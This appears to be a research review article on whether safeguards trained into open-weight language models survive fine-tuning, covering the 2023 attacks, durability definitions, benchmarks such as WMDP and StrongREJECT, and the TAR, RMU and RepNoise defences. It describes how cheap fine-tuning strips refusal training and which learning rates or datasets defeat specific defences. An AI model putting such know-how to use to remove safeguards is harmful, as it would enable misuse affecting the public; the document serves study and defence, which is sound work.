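# Forecasts that safety safeguards in open-weight AI models would survive fine-tuning

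## Open-weight models, fine-tuning and what makes a safeguard durable

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights, or trained parameters, anyone can download, run and change. Before publishing a language model, developers usually train it to decline dangerous requests. In 2023 researchers showed that a short period of further training, known as fine-tuning, undoes this at trivial cost. Several groups responded in 2024 with methods they expected to withstand fine-tuning, including representation noising and Tampering Attack Resistance. Papers on such defences often report resistance to thousands of training examples, but outside testers have confirmed much less. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts the best resistance found by anyone other than a method's inventors at several hundred training steps.

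### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training. A company that keeps them on its own servers and sells access through an interface can check who its customers are, screen prompts and answers with separate filter programs, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI went back to the previous version of its GPT-4o model after outside evaluators found excessive flattery and encouragement of self-harm in an update. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month, according to Casper and colleagues. OpenAI could take the files down, but existing copies would keep working.

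*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, 2025) sorts safeguards into four kinds: limiting what the model knows, training it to refuse, controlling its inputs and outputs from outside, and restricting who may use it. Access restrictions no longer apply when anyone can download the weights. Outside controls such as filters are separate programs that the user can decline to run, though shipping one alongside the weights still helps honest users. Defences that act while a customer is fine-tuning a model, or that repair it afterwards, have the same weakness because, as *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) points out, they presuppose a provider who runs the fine-tuning. That leaves only the safeguards the developer has trained into the weights, which the attacker also has.

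### Fine-tuning, and what it did to refusals in 2023

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a small, chosen dataset. Each example pairs an input with the reply that the trainer wants. The training program computes the probability that the model currently assigns to that reply, works out which way each weight would have to move to raise it, and moves the weights slightly in that direction. One such update is a step. Slightly simplified from Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, the procedure looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to the weights $\theta$ that minimises

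$$-\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid x_i;\ \theta + \Delta\theta)$$

where $x_i$ is an input and $a_i$ the wanted reply. Nothing in the formula separates a reply that summarises a contract well from a reply to a request that the original model would have refused. The same few lines of code serve both purposes.

Qi and colleagues measured how much harmful fine-tuning it takes to undo a model's safety training. They wrote 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories, based on the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. Their harmfulness rate is the share of answers graded 5. For Llama-2-7b-Chat, a small open-weight model from Meta, the rate was 0.3% before the attack. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples for five steps raised the rate to 50%, and using fifty examples raised it to about 80%. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that customers could fine-tune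 through OpenAI's interface, ten examples raised the rate from 1.8% to 88.8% and cost less than 20 cents. None of the training examples appeared in the test, so the models had not merely memorised a few bad answers.

The same researchers also found that fine-tuning can weaken safeguards without malicious intent. Llama-2-7b-Chat's harmfulness rate rose from 0.3% to 16.1% after they fine-tuned it on an ordinary, harmless instruction dataset.

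Two other groups reported similar results that October. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, subverted eight models from five organisations using 100 examples and one hour on a single graphics processor (GPU). Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, showed that a model ten times larger than the one above was also vulnerable. After fine-tuning that cost under $200, it refused only about 1% of harmful requests.

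Developers had used thousands or even millions of data points for safety training, and fine-tuning on a hundred or fewer reversed it. Qi and colleagues' explanation was that refusal training makes only fairly shallow changes to a model. The other two papers are consistent with this explanation, since both found that the models' ordinary abilities were intact after the attack. A model trained to refuse still contains the dangerous knowledge, so an attacker only has to change whether it answers. This is the appeal of unlearning, which is training meant to remove the knowledge itself.

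### A definition of durability

A safeguard is durable, in the sense of Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, if changing the weights cannot remove it, or can do so only with significantly more difficulty. "Significantly" needs a yardstick. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, supply the parts for one, and with lightly changed notation they are these:

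- $\theta_G$, the weights of a model with safeguard $G$ built in;
- $A_B$, a set of attacks that cost no more than a budget $B$, where each attack $a$ turns $\theta_G$ into new weights $a(\theta_G)$;
- $S$, a safety measure, which the evaluator takes after the attack;
- $C$, a capability measure, which the evaluator takes before it.

The safeguard is tamper-resistant if $S(a(\theta_G))$ stays high across a broad range of strong attacks while $C(\theta_G)$ also stays high. Read strictly, the first half is a claim about the worst attack in the set:

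$$\min_{a \in A_B} S(a(\theta_G))$$

Whether a safeguard counts as durable depends heavily on the attacker's assumed budget. Tamirisa and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter the weights at will but won't spend a significant fraction of what the original training cost. They give 500 steps of fine-tuning as an example of a reasonable limit. An attacker who could spend much more could train their own model without safeguards.

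Rosati and colleagues (2024), in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*, had drawn a related distinction six months earlier. Under strong resistance, no amount of fine-tuning pushes the model's harmfulness above a threshold set by the defender. Under weak resistance, an attacker can cross the threshold, but only after more training steps than they are able to run. *Representation Noising* (2024) turns this into an objective for the defender, who should maximise the minimum number of steps that a successful attack needs. Strong resistance looks unattainable. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data removes any model's safeguards, so a practical defence can only hope to make removal onerous. The newest work, *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), still limits the number of steps but requires a defence to hold against an attacker who also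 chooses the hyperparameters, the settings of the training run.

Tests of tamper resistance need to measure capability as well, because a developer could make a model resistant by ruining it. If the developer overwrote the weights with random noise, an attacker would have to train the model more or less from scratch, but, as Tamirisa and colleagues note, the model would be useless. Real defences can also degrade a model to some extent without anyone intending it, so a resistance figure is close to uninterpretable without a capability figure beside it.

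Capability also matters to an attacker, because fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it complies with any request but no longer has the knowledge to give a useful answer. Hossain and colleagues therefore accept an attack only if the model's score on a broad knowledge exam falls by no more than 10% of its starting score. They concede that a real attacker might not care about this limit, and use it mainly to avoid counting broken models as dangerous.

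Rosati and colleagues add two conditions. A defence should hold against harmful data that the defender never saw, since attackers will not use the defender's dataset. The model should also still learn harmless tasks at about the normal speed. They treat the second condition as optional because a model that cannot learn anything new is still protected, but people who want to fine-tune it for harmless tasks would then have a reason to break the protection.

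A claim of durability therefore needs a threat model that states what the attacker can do and with what resources. Qi and colleagues, in their 2024 paper, compare this with the certification of safes. A safe rated TL-15 withstands an expert who attacks it with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. The rating does not cover explosives or longer attacks. Most tests of safeguards in language models have similarly covered only fine-tuning, although an attacker with the weights can also prune parts of the network, merge it with another model or interfere with its internal activations while it runs.

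Comparing a model's safeguard to a safe understates the effect of a single break-in, because someone who removes the safeguard can upload the modified model for everyone else to use. Casper and colleagues report that thousands of open-weight text models with deliberately disabled safeguards already exist.

### The average attack and the best attack

Suppose a developer removes hazardous biology knowledge from a model and then runs five fine-tuning attacks on it. In this invented example, the five resulting models score 25, 26, 30, 28 and 62% on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of such knowledge on which guessing earns 25%. The mean is 34%, so a paper could truthfully report that the attacks recovered little on average. But an attacker who runs the same five attacks would keep the model that scores 62%.

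The mean also depends on how many weak attacks are included. Adding five more that each leave the model at 25% would lower it to 30%, even though the safeguard would be no stronger. A 2024 evaluation had a similar problem. It averaged over 28 attack configurations, two of which used a low-compute variant of fine-tuning and succeeded. Qi and colleagues pointed out that those two together counted for only 2/28 of the average.

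Worst-case figures are flawed too, because they depend on how thoroughly testers searched for attacks. Adding attacks can raise the maximum but never lower it, so the highest score measured is a lower bound on what an attacker could reach. A defence can therefore look excellent in the worst case because no skilled tester has tried to break it.

Averages are still useful. Hossain and colleagues report the mean over malicious attacks alongside the worst case because the mean indicates how much searching an attacker might have to do. Ordinary users may also break a safeguard by accident, as happened with the harmless dataset in 2023. Qi and colleagues call this the average-case safety problem and distinguish it from the worst-case security problem of stopping every adversary. A method that did well against accidental damage could be worth having for that reason. But most of this research is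 motivated by the fear that models will help people make weapons, and a single successful attack could be enough for that.

### What the common measures leave out

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It consists of four-choice questions written by experts in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The version in common use has 3,668 questions, which *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) breaks down into roughly 1,270 on biology, 1,990 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of weapons knowledge, so that the test reveals little of that knowledge itself. To check that the proxy reflects more hazardous knowledge, Li and colleagues also tested two models on 122 biology questions that they judged too sensitive to publish. Both models scored about the same on these as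 on the public ones, before and after unlearning.

Zephyr-7B, an ordinary small model of the time, scored 65.5% on the biology part, so the 62% in the invented example would be nearly a full recovery.

The benchmark's creators acknowledge that a high score does not prove danger, because a model may know the facts but lack the reasoning to combine them into a weapon. They were more confident about low scores, which they took as a sign that the knowledge is probably missing. That inference now looks too generous, because a model may lose the ability to pick the right letter and still give the answer in free text. This is one reason Qi and colleagues warn against inferring successful unlearning from this test alone. Guessing can also inflate scores. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models reach about 50% on the biology questions when they see only the answer options. Removing the questions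 that models could guess in this way left a "robust" subset of 868. A score of 40% on the full set could therefore come from leftover knowledge or from good guessing.

WMDP also doesn't measure whether a model will refuse harmful requests, because its questions are innocuous enough that models rarely refuse them. To test safeguards that depend on refusal, researchers long relied on the attack success rate, which is the share of harmful requests to which the attacked model gives a harmful answer. This rate depends on which requests the testers chose and what they counted as a success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of these rates are between figures that aren't comparable.

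The most common mistake is to count every non-refusal as a successful attack. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, cite an earlier paper that claimed a 43% success rate against GPT-4 just from translating requests into Scots Gaelic. When they tried to reproduce this result, the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. On a scale from 0 to 1, a simple search for refusal phrases rated attacks 0.48 higher on average than human graders did.

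Their replacement, the StrongREJECT score, has another language model grade each answer:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing}}{2}$$

"Refused" is graded 0 or 1, while specificity and convincingness are each graded from 0 to 1. An answer that complies, sounds fully convincing (1) and is half specific (0.5) earns 0.75. A refusal earns 0, as does fluent nonsense that is neither specific nor convincing. This method's scores were off by about 0.01 on average compared with those of the same human graders.

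StrongREJECT's weakness as a test of open-weight safety is its prompts. The 313 prompts fall into six categories: illegal goods and services, non-violent crimes, hate and discrimination, disinformation, violence, and sexual content. None of the categories covers weapons of mass destruction. Souly and colleagues also chose prompts that a person with internet access could answer well in an hour or less, which makes grading easy and publication safe. A high score therefore shows that a model will help with ordinary wrongdoing, but not whether it can provide information that a search engine can't.

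Dombrowski and colleagues try to account for both compliance and knowledge by multiplying the rate at which a model complies with requests about biological weapons by its accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. With invented figures, a model that scores 70% on the questions but complies with only 5% of requests gets 0.035. If fine-tuning raises compliance to 95% and leaves the knowledge unchanged, the product rises to 0.665. They acknowledge that this estimate is crude. A direct test would need realistic weapons questions with expert answers, but they know of no such benchmark and think publishing one could itself be a security risk.

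## What was predicted in 2023 and 2024

In 2024 the people building safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning were publicly optimistic, but they mostly stated goals and hopes. Only a few of their statements were forecasts that later tests could prove wrong, and some of those were worded as results. Hardly any included a date or a number.

### Raising the cost of misuse

The approach that drew most of the optimism goes back to *Self-Destructing Models*, a Stanford paper from November 2022 that was presented at a conference the following August. Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022) assumed that the weights of powerful models would sooner or later become generally accessible, whether developers released them or someone leaked them. They therefore wanted a last line of defence inside the weights, which would make harmful fine-tuning so difficult "that an adversary would rather start from scratch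 than use the pretrained model" while keeping the model useful for permitted tasks.

They also gave a formula for success. For an attacker who has $n$ training examples, the benefit of starting from a pretrained model with weights $\theta$ is

$$\mathcal{E}^n(\theta) = \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M(f(\theta, D_n)) - \max_{f \in \mathcal{F}} M(f(\theta^r, D_n))$$

where $D_n$ is the attacker's dataset, $\mathcal{F}$ the set of fine-tuning procedures the attacker can afford to try, $M$ the performance on the harmful task, and $\theta^r$ a set of random weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the attacker's best attempt reaches 85% accuracy from an ordinary pretrained model and 58% from random weights. The pretrained model is then worth 27 points to the attacker. A protected model that never gets the attacker past 58% is worth nothing, and that is the ideal. Because both terms take the attacker's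 best attempt, this is a worst-case standard.

Henderson and colleagues defined a second version that measures the computing power an attacker saves, but left it for future work. This matters for scoring because the 2024 claims are mostly about computing power, counted in training steps.

The experiment was very small, using BERT-tiny, a miniature language model, and a collection of professional biographies. The permitted task was to recognise a person's profession, and the blocked task was to recognise their gender. During training, the method repeatedly simulated an attacker fine-tuning the model for the blocked task, then adjusted the weights to make the simulated attack less successful. Simulating 16 steps was enough to hold a test attacker to roughly the performance it would get from random weights, even though that attacker could train for up to 1,000 steps and try 50 combinations of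 settings. An older technique, which tried to erase the gender information without simulating fine-tuning, had no visible effect.

Henderson and colleagues called the work "only a first step", hoped that self-destructing models could become one tool among several, and warned of over-confidence. Their only real forecast was pessimistic: there would likely be "a back-and-forth where adversaries learn to overcome some techniques". They also noted that the method requires a developer to know the harmful task beforehand and have data on it. The method had not yet been shown to work on larger models, on related data not seen in training, or against stronger attacks such as adapters, which train a small set of added weights. In Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023), Henderson described the area as "extremely nascent" but exciting.

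### The claims in the TAR paper

In August 2024, Tamirisa and colleagues applied the same idea, training a model against simulated fine-tuning, to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much larger chat model from Meta. They called their method Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). They tested the trained model with 28 fine-tuning attacks of up to 5,000 steps and reported that after nearly all of them, the model scored close to chance on the biosecurity questions of WMDP.

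That much is a measurement. The abstract goes further and describes safeguards that adversaries "cannot remove" even after thousands of steps. The measurement covers 28 attacks that the defenders chose, whereas "cannot" covers everyone else's attacks too, so it amounts to a forecast of what outside testers would find. The paper's threat model supplies a number to hold it to: an attacker who fine-tunes for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. (A later version gives 500.)

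The best-known claim, from Tamirisa and colleagues, is that tamper resistance is "a tractable problem". They write in the abstract that their results demonstrate this, but in the analysis they use "tractable" to mean that "progress can be made", and elsewhere they conclude only that strong resistance "may be possible". If the claim is only that progress can be made, it is almost impossible to refute, since even a defence that forced attackers to run twenty steps instead of ten would count. Reading it as a promise to solve the problem goes beyond anything they said. A fairer test is whether later defences can, without ruining the model, withstand the outsiders who broke earlier ones.

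The statement that future work "could easily address" a remaining weakness applies only to parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a low-compute method that trains a small number of weights instead of all of them. Two of the 28 attacks used it. Tamirisa and colleagues offered the statement as a hypothesis, because they had been able to patch particular vulnerabilities in a targeted way.

The gap of two out of 28 matters because parameter-efficient fine-tuning is the cheap way to fine-tune a model. Lermen and colleagues had used it for their $200 attack in 2023, and Henderson and colleagues had listed adapters, which belong to the same family, among untested attacks. A patch for one known attack is also weak evidence that a defence will withstand the next one. The forecast should therefore count as right only if a later defence survives versions of parameter-efficient fine-tuning that its inventors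 did not train against.

Mantas Mazeika, who developed the method with Tamirisa and other colleagues, said in an October 2024 presentation that it was "crazy and surprising" to see it work on large language models. He also acknowledged that the method reduced some of the model's ordinary ability.

### Hopes, and a rival forecast

Press coverage included several predictions that are not in the paper. Knight (2024) reported on the work for WIRED on August 2 in *A New Trick Could Block the Misuse of Open Source AI*, with comments from two people who worked on it and two outsiders.

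Mazeika's stated goal was to make breaking a safeguard expensive enough to deter most adversaries, which is less demanding than Henderson and colleagues' standard. If training a model from scratch costs $10 million and a new defence raises the cost of removing its safeguards from $200 to $20,000, many hobbyists would give up. But a well-funded group would hardly notice, since removal would still cost only 0.2% as much as starting over. It is also hard to tell whether most adversaries have been deterred, because people share models whose safeguards have been removed. Checking whether a defence meets the goal therefore requires evidence of both what removal costs and whether stripped copies of protected models circulate anyway.

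Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and is a senior author of the TAR paper, hoped that the research community would build more and more robust safeguards. It would be unfair to score this hope as a prediction, but we can still check whether the trend appeared. Henderson, by then at Princeton and not involved in TAR, thought the approach seemed to hold up at scale. He was judging results that TAR's developers had just reported, so his assessment is only as reliable as those results.

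Stella Biderman, who heads the open-source research group EleutherAI, countered that if the worry is that models will give out information about weapons of mass destruction, the right place to intervene is the training data, not the finished model. This recommendation implies a testable prediction: a model that never read the dangerous text should resist fine-tuning better than one that read it and was then trained to forget or withhold it. The argument applies only to knowledge, because filtering the data does little to stop a model from writing threats or scams, which require no specialist knowledge.

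Hendrycks had made a more definite forecast about unlearning that March. When Li and colleagues published the WMDP test together with a method for removing the knowledge it measures, he told TIME that he hoped unlearning would become "ubiquitous practice" in future models. He also argued that the technique was likely to be robust, since the researchers had tried several ways of recovering the knowledge. TIME itself wrote in the same article that unlearning will not work once developers release the weights, because bad actors could re-teach the model, for example by showing it virology papers. It is unclear whether Hendrycks meant his remark to cover that case, which is the only one that matters for open-weight models.

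### Those who expected fine-tuning to win

Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that people had considered the problem of making safeguards survive fine-tuning "very challenging and by some intractable", because no method had yet provided substantial robustness. They did not name these people.

"Intractable" could mean that no safeguard withstands an attacker with unlimited resources, which nobody in this debate disputed, or that no safeguard hinders attackers enough to be worth having. The disagreement is over the second claim, and TIME's flat statement about released weights falls on the pessimistic side of it.

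In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, published a report on open-weight models. Its *Background* chapter observed that adversaries can fine-tune safeguards away and then distribute the model freely, "ultimately limiting the value of mitigation techniques". The passage described the models of the day. Read as a forecast, it implies that new kinds of training won't do much to help safeguards survive fine-tuning.

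The pessimists also had an argument against Biderman's proposal. *Public Safety*, another chapter of the NTIA report, quotes a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security about Evo, a model trained on DNA sequences. Less than a month after Evo's release, someone had fine-tuned it on data about the protein shells of a class of viruses that infect humans. The center concluded that once weights are public, a developer's decision to leave out dangerous capabilities "is far from final". The case shows that users can quickly add new data to a model. The comment does not establish how well Evo performed afterwards or what it would have cost to make it dangerous, and the value of filtering depends on both.

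### What policymakers expected

In 2024, US agencies did not assume that safeguards would last. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) thought that weakening a model's ability to produce dangerous information before releasing it "may work", but said there was limited technical understanding of how well different safeguards perform. It also thought the protections available to closed models might be significantly stronger.

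NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights "at this time", but to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some models later. This advice did not depend on tamper resistance, because the agency judged that no current model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than sources already on the internet. The agency thought future models might give more help. If they did, the durability of their safeguards would matter much more.

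In the same month, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published draft guidance titled *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024). The guidance lists example safeguards that developers can consider, including data filtering and training models in ways "that make it more difficult for subsequent fine-tuning to remove safeguards", for which it cites Henderson and colleagues' paper. The institute did not predict that either would succeed. It noted that the effectiveness of safeguards varies widely and told developers to establish reliable evidence that safeguards work before relying on them.

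The draft was also fairly specific about what this evidence should be. A developer who believes that attackers are unlikely to misuse a model should have evidence that a well-resourced team tried to misuse it and failed. The team should preferably be outsiders with no stake in the result, and the developer should consider attackers who have the weights. Developers should also leave a margin of safety, since attackers keep learning how to get around safeguards after release. But the institute warned that effective techniques for evaluating safeguards under real-world conditions were lacking. A developer who followed the draft in July 2024 could have tried tamper-resistant training, but would have had trouble justifying a decision to rely on it.

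SB 1047, a California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, mainly covered models that took more than $10^{26}$ operations and $100 million to train. The version that passed in late August, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), required developers to take reasonable care that neither a model nor its derivatives, including versions modified by others, posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Developers' tests had to assess the risks of later modifications, which the bill defined to include "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse". Developers also had to report a critical failure of "controls limiting the ability to modify" a model if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. But none of the eight duties that applied before training mentioned tamper-resistant training or any other way of hardening the weights.

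Amendments that month left the original developer more exposed in one respect. The *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* explains that anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning a covered model is not a "developer" and has no obligations. An attack like those of 2023, which cost $200 or less, would fall far below that threshold, so any duty to anticipate it would have rested with the company that released the weights.

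Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*, published in July while the bill was still changing, argued that Meta probably couldn't stop others from fine-tuning away its restrictions, so the only way to comply might be not to release the weights. Reason complained that the bill gave no concrete guidance on which guardrails would protect a developer from liability. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary (2024), Wiener responded that the bill encourages developers to reduce risks early without unduly burdening open models. He cited the $10 million threshold and amendments that limit key requirements to models "controlled by the developer", but he did not cite safeguards that would survive release.

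Tamirisa and colleagues presented their safeguard partly as a way to ease this conflict. They argued that developers already risk liability under ordinary negligence law if malicious actors can easily customise their models, and that robust safeguards would help open-weight models comply with regulation. Hendrycks had an interest in both the safeguard and SB 1047, since he also headed the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, so developers never had to show under it that a safeguard would last.

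### Seven claims to score

The forecasters set no deadlines and, apart from the step counts in the TAR paper, gave no thresholds. The tests below are therefore reconstructions, to be applied to the evidence available by late 2026. Evaluations by other researchers count for more than those by a safeguard's inventors. Each safeguard is judged against the strongest attack found that leaves the model otherwise capable.

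| Claim | Who made it | Evidence that would confirm it | Evidence that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards like TAR's withstand 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on a large language model | Tamirisa and colleagues, August 2024; Henderson thought the approach seemed to hold up | Outside testers who choose their own settings fail to restore the blocked ability within 5,000 steps | One attack within that budget restores most of it |
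| Tamper resistance is "a tractable problem", and safeguards will become more and more robust | Tamirisa and colleagues; Hendrycks, as a hope, in Knight | Newer defences survive second-party attacks that broke older ones, at a small cost in ability | Outsiders break new defences about as cheaply as old ones, or the defences survive only by crippling the model |
| Later work "could easily address" parameter-efficient fine-tuning | Tamirisa and colleagues, as a hypothesis | A follow-up defence soon resists this kind of attack, including versions it did not train against | The weakness persists, or fixes hold only against the attacks used in training |
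| Higher costs can deter most adversaries | Mazeika, as a goal, in Knight | Removal costs far more than the $200 of 2023, and stripped copies of protected models are rare | Removal stays cheap, or stripped copies are easy to download |
| Unlearning will be robust and become ubiquitous | Hendrycks in TIME, March 2024; robustness as a forecast, ubiquity as a hope | Removed knowledge stays gone under fine-tuning, and major open-weight developers adopt the technique | A little further training brings the knowledge back, or few developers use it |
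| The right place to intervene is the training data | Biderman in Knight, August 2024 | Under the same attacks, models trained on filtered data resist longer than models treated afterwards | Filtered models regain the knowledge as fast, or attackers can cheaply supply what is missing |
| Fine-tuning will keep limiting the value of any safeguard in released weights | NTIA, July 2024; TIME in stronger terms, on unlearning | Attackers can remove every known safeguard, including data filtering, at trivial cost | Outsiders confirm at least one safeguard that makes removal substantially more expensive |

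## Unlearning and representation noising in 2024

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge inside a model, so in 2024 two groups tried to remove it. In March, Li and colleagues published the WMDP test and an unlearning method now usually called Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). In May, Rosati and colleagues published *Representation Noising* (RepNoise), which they designed to withstand fine-tuning. Both methods scramble a model's internal response to dangerous text. Between June and November, four other groups found that a little more training brings back most of what RMU and similar methods appear to remove, even when the training text doesn't contain the answers.

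### How RMU works

A language model processes text through a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which represent the text so far and serve as input to the next layer. RMU trains the model so that, at one chosen layer, dangerous text always produces roughly the same meaningless activations, while harmless text produces the same activations as before.

Dang, Pham and colleagues, in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024), give the loss that this training minimises. In slightly simplified notation it is

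$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x_F}\,\lVert h_{\theta}(x_F) - c\,u \rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x_R}\,\lVert h_{\theta}(x_R) - h_{\theta_0}(x_R) \rVert^2$$

where

- $x_F$ is a text from the forget set and $x_R$ a text from the retain set, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over such texts;
- $h_{\theta}(x)$ is the vector of activations at the chosen layer, averaged over the text, in the model under training;
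- $h_{\theta_0}(x)$ is the same vector in a frozen copy of the original model;
- $u$ is a random direction, drawn once and then fixed, and $c$ sets how far along it the target lies;
- $\alpha$ sets how much the second term counts against the first.

Suppose the activations had only two components, with $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $c = 10$. The target is then $(6, 8)$. A dangerous passage with activations $(2, 5)$ is at a squared distance of $16 + 9 = 25$ from the target. A harmless passage whose activations have drifted from $(1, 4)$ to $(1.5, 4)$ has a squared distance of 0.25, which is multiplied by $\alpha = 100$ to give 25. A drift of half a unit on harmless text therefore adds as much to the loss as a miss of five units on dangerous text, and this heavier penalty protects the model's other abilities.

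After training, the layers above the chosen one receive nearly the same vector for every dangerous question, so they have little information to distinguish the questions. Dang and colleagues show that if the activations match the target up to a small random error, the model's scores for possible next words also become random. This would explain why RMU models answer such questions with mistakes or gibberish. Dang and colleagues also found that the method works less well in the middle and later layers, where activations can already be longer than $c$ and the first term fails to converge.

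One version of the WMDP paper describes a variant, Contrastive Unlearn Tuning, that uses a meaningful direction instead of a random one. Li and colleagues computed this direction by prompting the model as a novice in a subject, then as an expert, and subtracting the expert activations from the novice ones. For biology, the forget set consisted of research papers on the relevant topics. They had also collected a retain set of harmless text on closely related subjects, but general encyclopaedia articles worked better. The related text tended to restore the knowledge that unlearning was meant to remove, which was an early hint of the relearning results.

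The variant cut Zephyr-7B's score on the WMDP biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to guessing, and lowered its score on a broad knowledge exam only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The losses on the broad exam were concentrated in the subjects closest to the targeted knowledge. The model's virology score fell from 52.4% to 22.9% and its computer security score from 63% to 50%, while its college biology score hardly changed. Li and colleagues acknowledged that the method removes introductory virology knowledge along with hazardous virology knowledge.

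They also checked whether the knowledge was merely hidden, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read the right answer off a model's activations. They concluded that the method does more than mask the information, because the probes did only slightly better than chance. But when they fine-tuned an unlearned model on cybersecurity text, its score on the cybersecurity questions came back. They said that the method does not prevent relearning in open-weight models and that malicious users can trivially put the information back. Hendrycks's remark to TIME about robustness is therefore consistent with his paper only if he meant closed models.

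### How RepNoise works

Rosati and colleagues considered how likely an attacker's training run is to get from the released weights to harmful ones within a given number of steps. They argued that this is least likely when the model's activations carry as little information as possible about harmful text. Their proof leaves out the randomness of training and a term that they admit might play a major role, so it is better read as a motivation for the method than as a guarantee.

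The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RepNoise}} = \ell_{\text{stability}} + \alpha\,\ell_{\text{noise}} - \beta\,\ell_{\text{ascent}}$$

- $\ell_{\text{stability}}$ is the model's ordinary prediction error on harmless text. Keeping it low preserves the model's abilities.
- $\ell_{\text{ascent}}$ is the same error on harmful answers. Because of the minus sign, training pushes it up, so the model gets worse at producing them.
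- $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ is the distance between the activations that harmful answers produce and random noise from a bell curve. Training shrinks it.
- $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much the second and third terms count.

The noise term is the new idea. A model can become bad at writing harmful answers while its lower layers still represent them in full, in which case an attacker only needs to repair the last stage. Rosati and colleagues rely here on a standard result in information theory, the data-processing inequality:

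$$I(X;Y) \le I(X;Z)$$

Here $X$ is the harmful text, $Z$ the activations it produces, $Y$ the output computed from those activations, and $I$ the amount of information one quantity carries about another. The output can't carry more information about the text than the activations do, so if the activations are pure noise, the output carries no information about the text.

Each training pair consists of a harmful answer and a refusal to the same harmful question. The training skips the words that both versions share, so it scrambles the harmful answer and leaves the question alone. It measures the noise distance at every layer and averages the results. This is the main practical difference from RMU, which acts on one layer, and it mattered. When Rosati and colleagues held the ten lowest layers fixed while building the defence, the protection vanished, but holding the top dozen fixed made almost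 no difference.

### What RepNoise withstood

Tests of representation noising used Llama-2-7b-chat and a classifier that graded answers from 0 (harmless) to 1 (harmful). The original model scored 0.05. Fine-tuning on 10,000 harmful examples raised its score to 0.72–0.74, depending on the strength of the attack, while the protected model reached 0.12–0.13. A version without the noise term reached 0.70–0.77, no better than an undefended model. The protected model's general exam score fell by one point, and it learned five harmless tasks as well as the original did.

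These effects are large, and they were unusual for their time because *Representation Noising* was aimed at an attacker who already has the weights. But the main experiment used the same examples for the defence and the attack, which *Representation Noising* describes as the best case for a defender. A further test withheld whole categories of harm from the defence, such as crime or privacy violations, and the protection held, with scores no higher than 0.14. All of those categories came from one dataset, though. When the attack used a different collection of harmful questions, 100 examples were enough to raise the score to 0.74, compared with 0.06 for 100 examples from the original dataset.

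That result does not meet Rosati and colleagues' own condition that a defence should hold against unseen data. They suggest that defenders collect examples from every domain they want to block, but concede that defenders are unlikely to have data that overlaps much with an attacker's.

The second weakness is sensitivity to hyperparameters. Higher learning rates, which make each training step larger, defeated the defence, and so did more passes over the data at the upper end of the range tested. The result also depended on the random seed, the number that determines the chance elements of a training run. With one alternative seed, the defence failed under an attack it had survived in the main experiment, and with another it lasted longer. The main results come from a single seed instead of an average. The RepNoise paper discloses these limits and says the method should not yet count as a comprehensive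 defence. Since an attacker can change the learning rate by editing one number, the protection covered a fairly narrow set of attacks. Qi and colleagues examined this sensitivity when they re-tested RepNoise in December 2024.

Rosati and colleagues overstated one result when they reported that RepNoise defends against fine-tuning on a few harmless examples that make a model more obedient. On a five-point harmfulness scale, this training raised the original model's score from 1.02 to 4.2 and the protected model's from 1.03 to 3.4. The protected model did somewhat better, but 3.4 is too high to call the defence successful.

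### Relearning without the answers

If an unlearned model can state the facts it was meant to forget after being fine-tuned on them, it may have retained them all along or learned them again during fine-tuning. The relearning studies of 2024 avoided this ambiguity by keeping the answers out of the training text.

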